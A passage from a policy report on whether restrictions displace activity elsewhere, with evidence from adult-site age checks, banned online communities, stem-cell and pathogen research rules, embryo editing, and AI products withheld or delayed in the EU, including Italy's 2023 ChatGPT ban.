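The more serious weakness is that neither study could observe children, whom the laws were meant to protect. The indirect evidence from the panel is contradictory. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If teenagers behave like the younger group, leakage and evasion among teenagers are higher than average. But desktop viewing fell more in households with children than in those without.

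Leakage of 50 percent would cancel the benefit only if viewing on a site that ignored the law did a child twice as much harm as viewing on one that complied. Neither Pornhub nor XVideos checked ages before the laws, so for simple exposure to pornography the hazard ratio is close to 1. It could be higher for exposure to illegal material, since Pornhub had earlier removed all videos from unverified uploaders. A study that Brown and colleagues cite found that this removal sent visitors to competing sites, so a company's own restriction can also displace users.

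### Communities that large platforms banned

An online community that moves to a new site after a ban may become smaller but more extreme. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two such moves and found fewer participants after both. They counted 80,002 users in The_Donald during its last 120 days on Reddit and 38,510 on its new site in the following 120 days, a fall of 52 percent. Incels fell from 18,088 users to 2,270, or 87 percent. Both communities also attracted fewer newcomers.

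The volume of posts is less clear. The previous section's leakage rates of 45 and 27 percent appear to describe the immediate change when the communities moved. Over the full 120 days, the researchers collected 2.67 million posts from The_Donald's new site, against 2.95 million from Reddit. For Incels they collected about 411,000, against 358,000. By these totals, leakage was about 90 percent for The_Donald and 115 percent for Incels. With the hazard ratio of 1.4 used earlier for The_Donald, λρ would be about 1.3, and the ban would have increased toxic posting.

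The right figure depends on what the communities would have done if they had stayed. The_Donald's 120 days on the new site ran from late February to June 2020, in a presidential election year, and Incels had been growing quickly before its ban. Some of the later posting may be growth that would have happened anyway, and there is no direct way to subtract it because the study compares each community with its own past. The longer totals probably overstate leakage, while the figures for the break miss any recovery that the move itself made possible.

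A smaller community is not necessarily more extreme. Toxicity rose in The_Donald, and members used "we" and "they" more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger group identity. In Incels, most such measures did not change significantly.

Both communities were unusually well prepared to leave. The_Donald's moderators built a backup site months in advance, advertised it on Reddit, and let members reserve their old usernames. The leaders of Incels had discussed moving before the ban. Other banned communities had no such plan. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review earlier research on Reddit's 2015 bans, which found that people who stayed on Reddit used much less hate speech, even in the communities they joined next, so some of the displaced activity had moved to better-moderated places.

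Many who did leave Reddit soon left their new site too. Tomašević and colleagues studied six general-interest communities on Voat, where the number of regularly active users reached 11,267 in July 2015, just after Reddit banned a forum called FatPeopleHate, and later settled at 2,000 to 3,000. Even a brief influx can overwhelm a small site. Reddit's forum for funny posts had about 250,000 active users in an average month, while Voat's equivalent attracted 43,000 in total over its seven years. However, the researchers could not identify migrants directly, so they counted everyone who first appeared after a ban. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) also could not follow individuals from Reddit to Voat, and found that the amount of talk about migrating does not always match activity at the destination.

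### What made leakage high or low, and what applies to AI

Leakage was highest where the substitute was nearly identical. XVideos looks and works much like Pornhub and is also free, and people who lost access to Pornhub did not scatter to obscure sites. Electricity from a neighbouring state is the same product, and one simulation of California's carbon market put leakage at 45 percent. But many academics who left Twitter for Mastodon after Elon Musk bought the company came back because they had found no suitable alternative, according to research that *Reddit Rehab* (2025) reviews. A less careful provider therefore gains little from being permissive if its product is poor.

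How closely a downloadable AI model can substitute for a restricted one depends on the task and the date. Hugging Face found an open-weight model good enough to analyse a break-in, and many users would notice little difference in ordinary writing or programming. When only one company has a capability, users have to wait for a substitute, whereas XVideos was available on the first day of every age-verification law.

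Much of the difference between websites and factories comes from how hard it is to switch. A viewer can change sites in seconds, but a steelmaker that moves has to write off a plant, so carbon prices affected new investment more than existing production. Switching to an open-weight model is like changing websites when another company hosts the model. Running a large model privately is harder, since the user must buy or rent powerful chips and know how to operate them. That will deter casual users more than a well-funded criminal group. AI development is more like the factories. A company is unlikely to abandon a working data centre because of a new rule, but it may build the next one in another country, and the Chinese carbon pilots suggest that such decisions can change within a few years.

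People don't always switch when switching is easy. Most viewing on the complying adult sites continued there through VPNs, because evading the block was easier than giving up a preferred site. AI users can likewise stay with the cautious developer by giving a false location, buying access through a reseller or lying about their purpose. The restriction then fails to stop those users, but each request does no more harm than before, and the developer may still catch them.

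Downloadable models differ most from the other cases in how hard it is to enforce rules against the substitute. In the carbon simulations, leakage fell as schemes covered more of the world's emissions. XVideos gained visitors because it could ignore the law at little risk, but a state can still take its owner to court, and Florida has since sued. A government can put similar pressure on a company that hosts an open-weight model, but it has no such target once people have copied the model to their own machines. Diffusion of benefits is also unlikely once people run their own copies. A burglar may avoid a street because he isn't sure whether it has cameras, but someone running a model on a private computer knows that no provider is watching.

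## Did restricted biomedical research move to permissive countries?

Restricted biomedical research is a closer parallel to AI development than websites or factories are, because a small number of specialists might move and take their money and methods with them. Governments have restricted work on human embryos, dangerous pathogens and heritable changes to human genes. In each field, scientists could find a country with looser rules.

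### Human embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, using a method that destroys the embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory). Scientists could still derive new lines with private or state money, but those who also held federal grants had to do that work in a separate laboratory. The limit, which lasted until March 2009, mattered because federal money paid for 63 percent of American academic research and development, a figure that Levine (2008) cites in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*.

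In early counts, the United States seemed to be falling behind. In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 132 papers published by the end of 2004 that used or derived human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, significantly more of them came from outside the United States than from within it. But American institutions were still entering the field at about the same rate as foreign ones, and made up 32 of the 74 that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004.

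To help identify the cause of the gap in output, Levine compared stem cells with RNA interference, a technique for switching off genes that also dates from 1998 but caused no such controversy. Up to 2006, American scientists produced 47 percent of the papers building on RNA interference but only 36 percent of those building on Thomson's discovery. Singapore's share of stem-cell work was 8.8 times its share of comparable biomedical research, and Israel's was 6.5 times. China did unusually well in both fields, which Levine attributed to its rapid economic growth and rising investment in science, so part of its gain in stem-cell research was not due to restrictions elsewhere.

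Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, made the most careful estimate of how much American work the policy prevented. They took 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how many later papers cited each one every year, separating American authors from foreign ones. In simplified form, they estimated

R = (change in the US-to-foreign ratio for stem cells) ÷ (change in the same ratio for RNA interference).

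If American science were falling behind in general, both ratios would fall and R would stay at 1. An R of 0.6 would mean that American stem-cell work was 40 percent below the level expected from the other field. The full regression also adjusts for the popularity and age of each founding paper.

American output was about 59 percent below the predicted level in 2002 and 2003, and averaged 29 percent below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically significant. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those at other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 that had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not significantly afterwards. State money came too late to start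 the recovery, since no state awarded research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

By contrast, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers up to 2010 and found no significant effect on total American output. It also gave more credit to the states, which provided $250 million in 2007. Publications then rose in the states that had funded the research early and fell in those that never did. California and Massachusetts, which together produced 42 percent of American papers, were already strong in biology, so their funding explains only part of this growth.

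The two results conflict less than they appear to. Scientists published only 42 stem-cell papers in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the decade's total mostly reflects the later years, when American research had recovered. That recovery may not have lasted. In *The race is on*, DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues (2012) found that American publication slowed relative to other countries between 2008 and 2010 and fell in 2010.

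The share of the world's papers from countries with stricter rules fell much more. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Japan and France, as constrained by law or strong cultural norms, and 34 as permissive. The table gives each group's share.

| Countries | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal funding limits) | 34 | 29 | 34 |
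| Permissive | 54 | 43 | 37 |
| Constrained | 11 | 28 | 25 |

The constrained countries' share of embryonic stem-cell research was less than half their share of the other two fields. This suggests that a legal ban held back domestic research much more than a limit on one funding source did. Scientists in those countries may also have been less interested in the work.

None of these studies measured a leakage rate, and one can't be inferred from the ratio of American to foreign output. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have published 100 papers without the policy. If the policy prevents 33 American papers and nothing moves abroad, American output is 67 percent of foreign output. If it prevents 20 American papers and all 20 appear abroad instead, the totals are 80 and 120. The ratio is again 67 percent, even though leakage is zero in the first case and complete in the second.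 Shares of world output have the same defect, because when one country's share falls, the rest of the world's share rises even if no research moved.

There is better evidence that some work moved, though nobody knows how much. Vakili and colleagues found that American stem-cell scientists worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained ones. In the comparison fields, the ratio was 1.5. They also describe a study by Moon and Cho of the derivation of new cell lines, the work that Bush's policy targeted most directly. The American share of that work fell, and permissive countries increased their efforts, especially between 2002 and 2005. People in China, India and Brazil told another researcher in interviews that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

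The countries where this work went did not generally have weaker safeguards. Britain allowed scientists to derive new stem cell lines, but a statutory regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, had to license each project. Privately funded American laboratories faced no national restriction. A scientist who responded to Bush's policy by finding a private donor could therefore end up with less supervision than one who moved to London. South Korea is the counterexample, since Hwang Woo-suk used eggs from junior members of his laboratory there and published two celebrated papers that turned out to be fraudulent. Oversight makes little difference, however, to people who object to destroying embryos, because they count the same harm wherever it happens. For them the hazard ratio is 1, and a funding limit fails only if all the work moves.

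### Gain-of-function research on pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. The controversial kind makes a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread, so that scientists can learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape and start a pandemic.

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, halted 21 projects and later let about half of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a framework that required a panel to review the riskiest proposals before they could be funded.

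The surviving grant records do not fit the common claim that the pause drove this work to China, and in particular to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In mid-2014, several months before the pause, NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, which passed roughly $600,000 of it to the Wuhan institute over five years to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth chose the institute's scientists for their expertise, since they had already been collecting such viruses in southern China for a decade.

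The pause also covered American-funded research abroad. It stopped work in the Rotterdam laboratory of Ron Fouchier, who had made an H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth whether the pause applied to its planned experiments in Wuhan, which would combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that it did not, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Ralph Baric's laboratory at the University of North Carolina had built a combined bat coronavirus with help from researchers in Wuhan, and according to the resulting 2015 paper, NIH reviewed that work and also allowed it to continue.

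So the pause did not stop this line of research in America, and the Wuhan experiments went ahead because officials judged that the rules did not cover them. NIH told Congress in 2021 that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth disputed that it had reported late. NIH added that the viruses in the experiments under this grant were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it, but that statement does not cover other experiments. Where the pandemic began is a separate question from whether the 2014 pause displaced any research.

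China was also doing such work with its own money. In 2013, before the pause, a team at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute published experiments that mixed genes from bird flu and human flu. Some of the resulting viruses spread between guinea pigs. The high-containment laboratory in Wuhan grew out of a 2004 agreement between France and China.

The part of the claim about safeguards has more support. Biosafety levels run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and Baric's team used level 3 for live SARS-like viruses. Shi Zhengli, who led the Wuhan research, told *Science* in 2020 that her laboratory had done its coronavirus work at levels 2 and 3. In a draft of a 2018 funding proposal, EcoHealth's president described level 2 work as a way to save money, and Baric commented that it would alarm American researchers. The Pentagon's research agency rejected the proposal. The draft suggests that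 weaker safeguards can attract work by making it cheaper, even without a ban at home. The hazard ratio may well have been above 1, but there is no good evidence that the pause caused any leakage to Wuhan.

In his order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, President Trump accused the Biden administration of overseeing dangerous research too loosely and of approving research funding in China. The White House's fact sheet described the order as ending support for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern like China and Iran". According to the Congressional Research Service, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace a 2024 policy. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), did not appear until July 2026.

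The new policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist drugs and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive funding if an independent body reviews it first. The policy also bans federal funding for any life-sciences research in a country of concern. In other foreign countries, an agency must assess the oversight of research that could threaten health or security before funding it.

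These rules could shift research to private funding within the United States, as happened with stem cells, or to laboratories abroad. Universities that receive federal funds must report privately funded work of this kind each year, but the government can only encourage institutions without federal funding to follow the rules, by warning that they may not qualify for grants later. Stopping the research nationwide would take an act of Congress. In November 2026 the law firm Jones Day (2026) noted that a working group was to explore that possibility. Abroad, Chinese laboratories can continue with Chinese money. The US government then loses the influence that came with its grants, though the Wuhan case suggests that this influence was small, since NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks and did not get them.

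Nobody can yet measure either effect. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the suspensions Trump ordered in 2025 remain in force until then. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that about 40 projects are still suspended, roughly half of them on tuberculosis. Critics quoted in the article object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. If the tuberculosis projects moved abroad, America would lose useful research, and the move would add little danger elsewhere.

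Scientists disagree about how broadly the government should define the forbidden work. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky experiments, welcomed case-by-case review of borderline projects because no list can anticipate every danger. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight, told Huxiu's source that the policy was so uncertain in practice that it could prove too lax or too strict. The stem-cell research partly supports his concern. Levine found that countries with long, unresolved policy debates tended to underperform, whatever rules they eventually adopted, and part of the 2001 fall in American output came before Bush had announced any policy. A vague rule can therefore drive away researchers it was not meant to stop.

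### Mitochondrial replacement and embryo editing

The clearest case of a team crossing a border to avoid a rule comes from fertility medicine. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, carry a little of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the egg of a woman with harmful mitochondrial mutations into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, so no American clinic can lawfully begin such a trial.

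John Zhang, a fertility doctor, prepared such an embryo in New York for a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. His team transferred it to the mother in Mexico, and a boy was born in April 2016. Zhang told *New Scientist* that Mexico had "no rules". Two legal scholars, César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano, later argued that the procedure had broken Mexican regulations, so the attraction may have been weak enforcement. Because only the transfer took place in Mexico, the FDA could object that Zhang had created the embryo in the United States and exported it. In 2017 the agency told him to stop marketing the technique.

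Britain had legalized the same procedure in 2015 and requires its regulator to approve each patient's treatment. In July 2025, a team in Newcastle reported eight births from it. The main difference in safeguards came after birth. The Newcastle doctors set up a programme to follow the children's development, whereas the parents of the boy in the Mexican case declined long-term testing unless he needed it medically. If he develops a problem later, other doctors may never learn of it. Zhang's patients could not have used the British route in 2016, because the regulator did not license a clinic until 2017.

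The European Commission uses the term "ethics dumping" for moving research that would be unacceptable in a scientist's own country to a place with weaker rules or enforcement, often a poorer one. Some researchers do this deliberately, and others through ignorance of local conditions. The Spanish newspaper *El País* reported a deliberate case in 2019, in which a team led by Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, of the Salk Institute in California, created embryos containing human and monkey cells in China to avoid legal difficulties at home. In this report's terms, ethics dumping is displacement with a hazard ratio above 1, regardless of how much research moves.

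The first gene-edited babies are a poor example of research moving to a permissive country, though people often describe them as one. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had studied in the United States, but he was working in his own country and had not gone there to escape foreign restrictions. Chinese guidelines already prohibited what he did, though they carried no specific criminal penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then amended its criminal law, and since March 2021 implanting a gene-edited embryo has carried a prison sentence of up to seven years in serious cases.

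China therefore went from looking permissive to having a harsher penalty than many Western countries in a little over two years. A forecast that research would move there would have missed this change if it had treated China's rules as fixed. But China tightened its rules only after an experiment had embarrassed the government, when three children with edited genes had already been born or were about to be. If a single experiment can do irreversible damage, tightening the rules afterwards provides only limited protection.

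Companies have since begun to look elsewhere. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco company that hopes to edit embryos to prevent hereditary disease, had considered places where this might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, has said the company will first establish whether editing is safe. Earlier that year, three organizations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies had called for a ten-year international moratorium on using gene editing to make babies. Investors are thus willing to fund the search for a permissive country, though no edited child is publicly known to have resulted.

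### How fair is the comparison with software?

Biomedical research depends on materials that a supplier can withhold. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that 67 percent of the early stem-cell papers used lines from a single institute in Wisconsin, and more than half used no others. Each laboratory had to sign an agreement to receive the Wisconsin lines. A government could slow the whole field by restricting that one supplier, but no single supplier controls an open-weight model once people have copied it. Training a leading model still requires scarce chips, so training is easier to control than use.

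Scientists and doctors also work under their own names. They need laboratory space, a licence and colleagues willing to publish with them, and they can lose all of these after one scandal. He Jiankui went to prison because he announced his experiment publicly. Someone who uses an AI model for fraud has no licence to lose and no reason to publish. AI researchers who want to publish or work for a reputable company can face professional sanctions, but no professional body can bar them from practising.

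Federal funding gave the US government leverage over biology research that it lacks over AI. Private companies fund the most advanced AI models, so conditions on federal grants would hardly affect them. The 2026 pathogen policy also places few limits on software. It permits purely computational research, even to design new forms of a biological agent, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The prohibition applies once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory, where inspectors can check the work.

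For these reasons, biomedical displacement is a poor guide to what AI users will do, but a better guide to AI development. Bush's policy left American stem-cell research well below its expected level for about three years, and the strongest universities then rebuilt it at home with other funding. A leading AI company facing a limit on one kind of training might likewise find a way around it at home before moving abroad. Biologists could make up a three-year setback, but three years is a long time in AI, where rivals may be only months behind.

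## What happened when AI products were withheld in the European Union?

Since 2023, AI companies have released several products in the European Union (EU) late, in reduced form or not at all, usually citing European law. These cases are more relevant to the displacement objection than the stem cell and steel cases are, because a European who can't get one AI product can often switch to another within minutes. What the companies did is fairly well documented, but researchers know much less about what would-be customers did instead. The best evidence of that comes from four weeks in 2023 when Italians lost access to ChatGPT.

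### Late and missing launches

Two laws caused most of the delays. The General Data Protection Regulation limits how companies collect and use personal data, including to train AI. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to let competitors' products work with their own.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
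| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Claude app | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None named |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Not licensed | – | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | DMA |
| OpenAI's Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | None named |
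| Live translation on AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | DMA |

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, does not appear in the table. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025. Meta said in 2024 that its difficulty was with data protection law, not the AI Act.

Google planned to launch Bard, its first chatbot, in the EU in June 2023. But the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's European business, said the company had not yet supplied an assessment of the risks to users' data. Google postponed the launch by about a month, added information and controls for users, and agreed to report back to the regulator three months later.

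In June 2024, the Irish regulator asked Meta to pause its plan to train its models on public posts by European adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then also held back Meta AI, the assistant built into its apps, saying that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience". Nine months later it released the assistant without image generation, using a model that it said it had not trained on EU users' data.

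Meta's Llama 3.2 was a family of open-weight models, some of which could interpret images as well as text. Europeans could download the text-only models, but the licence for the others gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. These people and companies could still use products that someone else had built with those models. Meta put the same exclusion in the licence for Llama 4 in April 2025.

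Apple announced in June 2024 that it would withhold Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, from the EU because the Digital Markets Act (DMA) might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones on 31 March 2025. Live translation through AirPods, Apple's earphones, came to the EU three months late, and Apple attributed the delay to extra engineering work for the DMA.

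### Compliance, bargaining or timing

A company that blames a law for a delay may be doing compliance work, pressuring the government, or releasing the product when it would have anyway. Bard is the strongest example of compliance work, since a regulator had asked for a document and Google changed the product. But Google may also have had commercial reasons to wait. It added support for more than 40 languages on the day Bard reached the EU, and a launch in April would have served few Europeans in their own language.

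Apple's explanation fits well with its decision to offer the features on European Macs from the start, since the DMA's duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. But Apple later released them on iPhones in the EU even though the EU had not relaxed the law. The same update introduced French, German, Italian and Spanish versions worldwide, so a German who wanted Apple Intelligence in German waited no longer than a German speaker in Switzerland, which is outside the EU. The five-month delay mainly affected people in the EU who were willing to use it in English.

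There is also some evidence of bargaining. A few days before releasing Llama 3.2, Meta joined Spotify, Ericsson and others in an open letter warning that Europe would miss out on such models unless regulators became more predictable. In September 2025 Apple listed the features that Europeans were missing and called for the DMA's repeal. Margrethe Vestager, who was the EU's competition commissioner when Apple first withheld features, read that decision as an admission that they would restrict competition. None of this proves that the companies invented their compliance problems, because a company with a real legal difficulty also has good reason to publicize it.

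Meta's case is the hardest to explain by compliance alone. If training on European posts was the obstacle, Meta could have released an assistant trained without them in 2024, as it did in 2025. Its decision to wait was partly a judgement about quality. The Llama licence reduced Meta's own dealings with Europeans but did little to protect their data, because other companies could still offer them the same models inside a product.

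In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) treat such behaviour as part of a contest in which governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies try to shape the rules or exploit the differences between them. Governments must then balance the risk of regulatory arbitrage, where rules differ and companies can serve everyone from the laxest country, against the risk of fragmentation, where each government enforces its own rules at its border and products differ from place to place. They expect groups of like-minded countries to try to harmonize their rules, but also expect conflicting interests to push countries towards isolation.

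On this distinction, the European delays are mostly fragmentation. Google, Meta and Apple made a separate version for Europe or released the usual one later. They did not move their laboratories to escape European law, since most were already outside the EU. There was therefore little displacement of development, the kind that pollution havens and stem-cell research illustrate, and only the use of AI products could shift.

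Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, also excluded the EU from the licences of several open-weight models in its Hunyuan family. A licence cannot physically stop Europeans from downloading a model, but it deters companies that take legal advice. A European business that lost access to Llama's vision models therefore could not assume that every Chinese developer would let it use their models instead.

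### Access to Claude Mythos

The most prominent access dispute of 2026 had little to do with European law. In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and limited access to selected organizations that could fix the flaws before attackers exploited them. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos“* put the first group at about 40 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access.

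The EU lobbied for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join them. Anthropic proposed this in late May, and months of argument about the type and scope of access followed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Diena.lt reported that one unsettled point was what access Anthropic would gain to EU systems through the model. Anthropic had also told the European Commission that it needed the US government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*.

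In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national-security grounds. Euronews reported in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) that Anthropic believed the government had learned of a possible way to defeat the safeguards on Fable 5, a model related to Mythos. According to *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept the preview version of Mythos, but ENISA was cut off. By then Anthropic had given roughly 200 organizations access to the preview.

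Washington later eased the order, and by 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The length of the delay depends on the starting point: BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counted five months of negotiations, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counted three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. ENISA still did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's institute did not get it either, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Britain is outside the EU and had been among the first foreign testers of the original model, so European regulation is unlikely to be the cause.

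While it waited, the EU turned to another American supplier, OpenAI. Mint reported that the EU had secured GPT-5.5 Cyber in May, and BDM reported that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra by September. OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber tools, so the EU did not move to a careless developer. The delay resulted from Anthropic's access rules and American export policy, and its main harm was probably lost time for European defenders.

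### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's block was closer to an experiment because it was sudden, affected one country and ended quickly. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train ChatGPT. It ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and from 1 April 2023 people in Italy could not open the chatbot. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding clearer information for users, a way to object to the use of their data, and an age check.

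In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared programmers in Italy with similar programmers in Austria, France and Spain, where ChatGPT remained available. They used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to follow more than 36,000 users across the four countries. The data covered four working days before the ban and four after it, stopping before Easter. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy to remove effects common to all four.

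The ban had no significant overall effect on whether Italian developers produced anything on a given day. The estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 9 percent. But Italian developers' chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4 percent.

Less experienced developers (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these developers had been losing time to ChatGPT's faulty code because they could not easily spot the errors. They also say ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

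*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an earlier version of the same research, reported a much more alarming drop of about 50 percent in the output of Italian developers for two working days. Output here meant releases, the finished versions of a program that developers publish for others to install. Only 2.4 percent of these developers published a release on an average day, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. It appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organization, and their total activity did not change significantly. The 2024 paper replaced this version, and the 50 percent figure is not a sound estimate of what Italy lost.

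Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban in *Beyond Code*, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks. They found that productivity, measured as the number of new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4 percent during the ban and then recovered. It fell by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that newer users did more.

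The papers cover different periods, which may explain part of this conflict. A beginner could work faster for a few days without checking a chatbot's mistakes, then get stuck on a problem that the chatbot would have solved. But Bonabi and colleagues found one of their largest falls, 7.9 percent, in the ban's first week, so timing can't explain all of it. The papers also define beginners differently and use different comparison countries. Together they support a small loss of output at most, and they don't establish whose output fell.

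### How Italians got round the block

Many Italians looked for a way back to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day of the ban, on a scale of 0 to 100, and about 21 points higher on average over the week. The scale measures search interest, not the share of Italians who searched for a VPN.

They also looked at Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Use of its unlisted entry points, called bridges, rose by about 9 percent over the week, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. Websites have more trouble recognizing and blocking bridges, so this pattern fits people trying to reach ChatGPT. However, the Tor data don't record which sites people visited, and neither measure shows what share of ChatGPT's Italian users regained access.

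To rule out error from VPN use, Bonabi and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the first week of the ban, when they assumed few people would have installed a VPN, and found that productivity fell by 8.7 percent. The rush of searches on the first working day makes their assumption doubtful. If many developers had a VPN by the first evening, even this larger figure understates how much productivity would have fallen if they had lost ChatGPT completely.

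The two papers disagree about whether Italians could use another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Claude and Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that no rival was available, because Bard reached Europe only in July 2023 and Claude only in May 2024. Bonabi and colleagues are more accurate about those two products, since Google had opened Bard only in the United States and Britain, and Anthropic offered Claude mainly to businesses that applied for it. But they overlook Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and still worked in Italy.

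GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant also built on OpenAI's technology, was another possible substitute. Bonabi and colleagues reasoned that if developers had switched to it, the ban would have reduced productivity less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in projects using those languages and by 8.5 percent in the others. The researchers concluded that the effects were similar and that developers had not switched in large numbers. But switching would produce a smaller fall in the supported languages, as observed, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount of it.

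Nearly all these routes led to OpenAI's models. A VPN user reached ChatGPT, and Copilot and Bing Chat used the company's models. An Italian developer put up PizzaGPT, a website that passed questions to OpenAI through its paid interface for programmers. People who typed private information into such a site had to trust its owner as well as OpenAI, so their privacy may have been slightly less protected than before. For most other harms the hazard ratio was close to 1, so displacement could at worst have cancelled the ban's benefit.

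Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a good test of whether people give up a chatbot when a government blocks it, and many evidently did not want to. We can't use it to learn whether they would switch to a less careful developer, because almost none were available in April 2023. An Italian who lost access to ChatGPT today could use a Chinese chatbot or run an open-weight model instead.

### Where other Europeans went

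No one seems to have published a measurement of where European users went when Bard, Meta AI and Apple Intelligence were withheld. Google, Meta and Apple have not released figures on Europeans who would have used these products, and outsiders can't easily count people who never had an account. Any estimate of the share who turned to other developers would be a guess.

The alternatives people had probably depended on the product. Much of Apple Intelligence works inside the phone's own apps, for example by summarizing notifications, and no outside company could fully replace that, so some Europeans probably went without. Someone who wanted Meta AI to answer questions or draft messages could use ChatGPT, which was better known and had been back in Italy since 2023. For people who did this, the restriction on Meta shifted their use to another American company.

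Businesses that wanted an open-weight model able to interpret images could choose a European or a Chinese one. Mistral, a French company, had released Pixtral two weeks before Llama 3.2, and Alibaba had released Qwen2-VL about a month before Llama 3.2, so withholding Meta's model did not delay anyone willing to use a rival. How many European developers chose each alternative is unknown.

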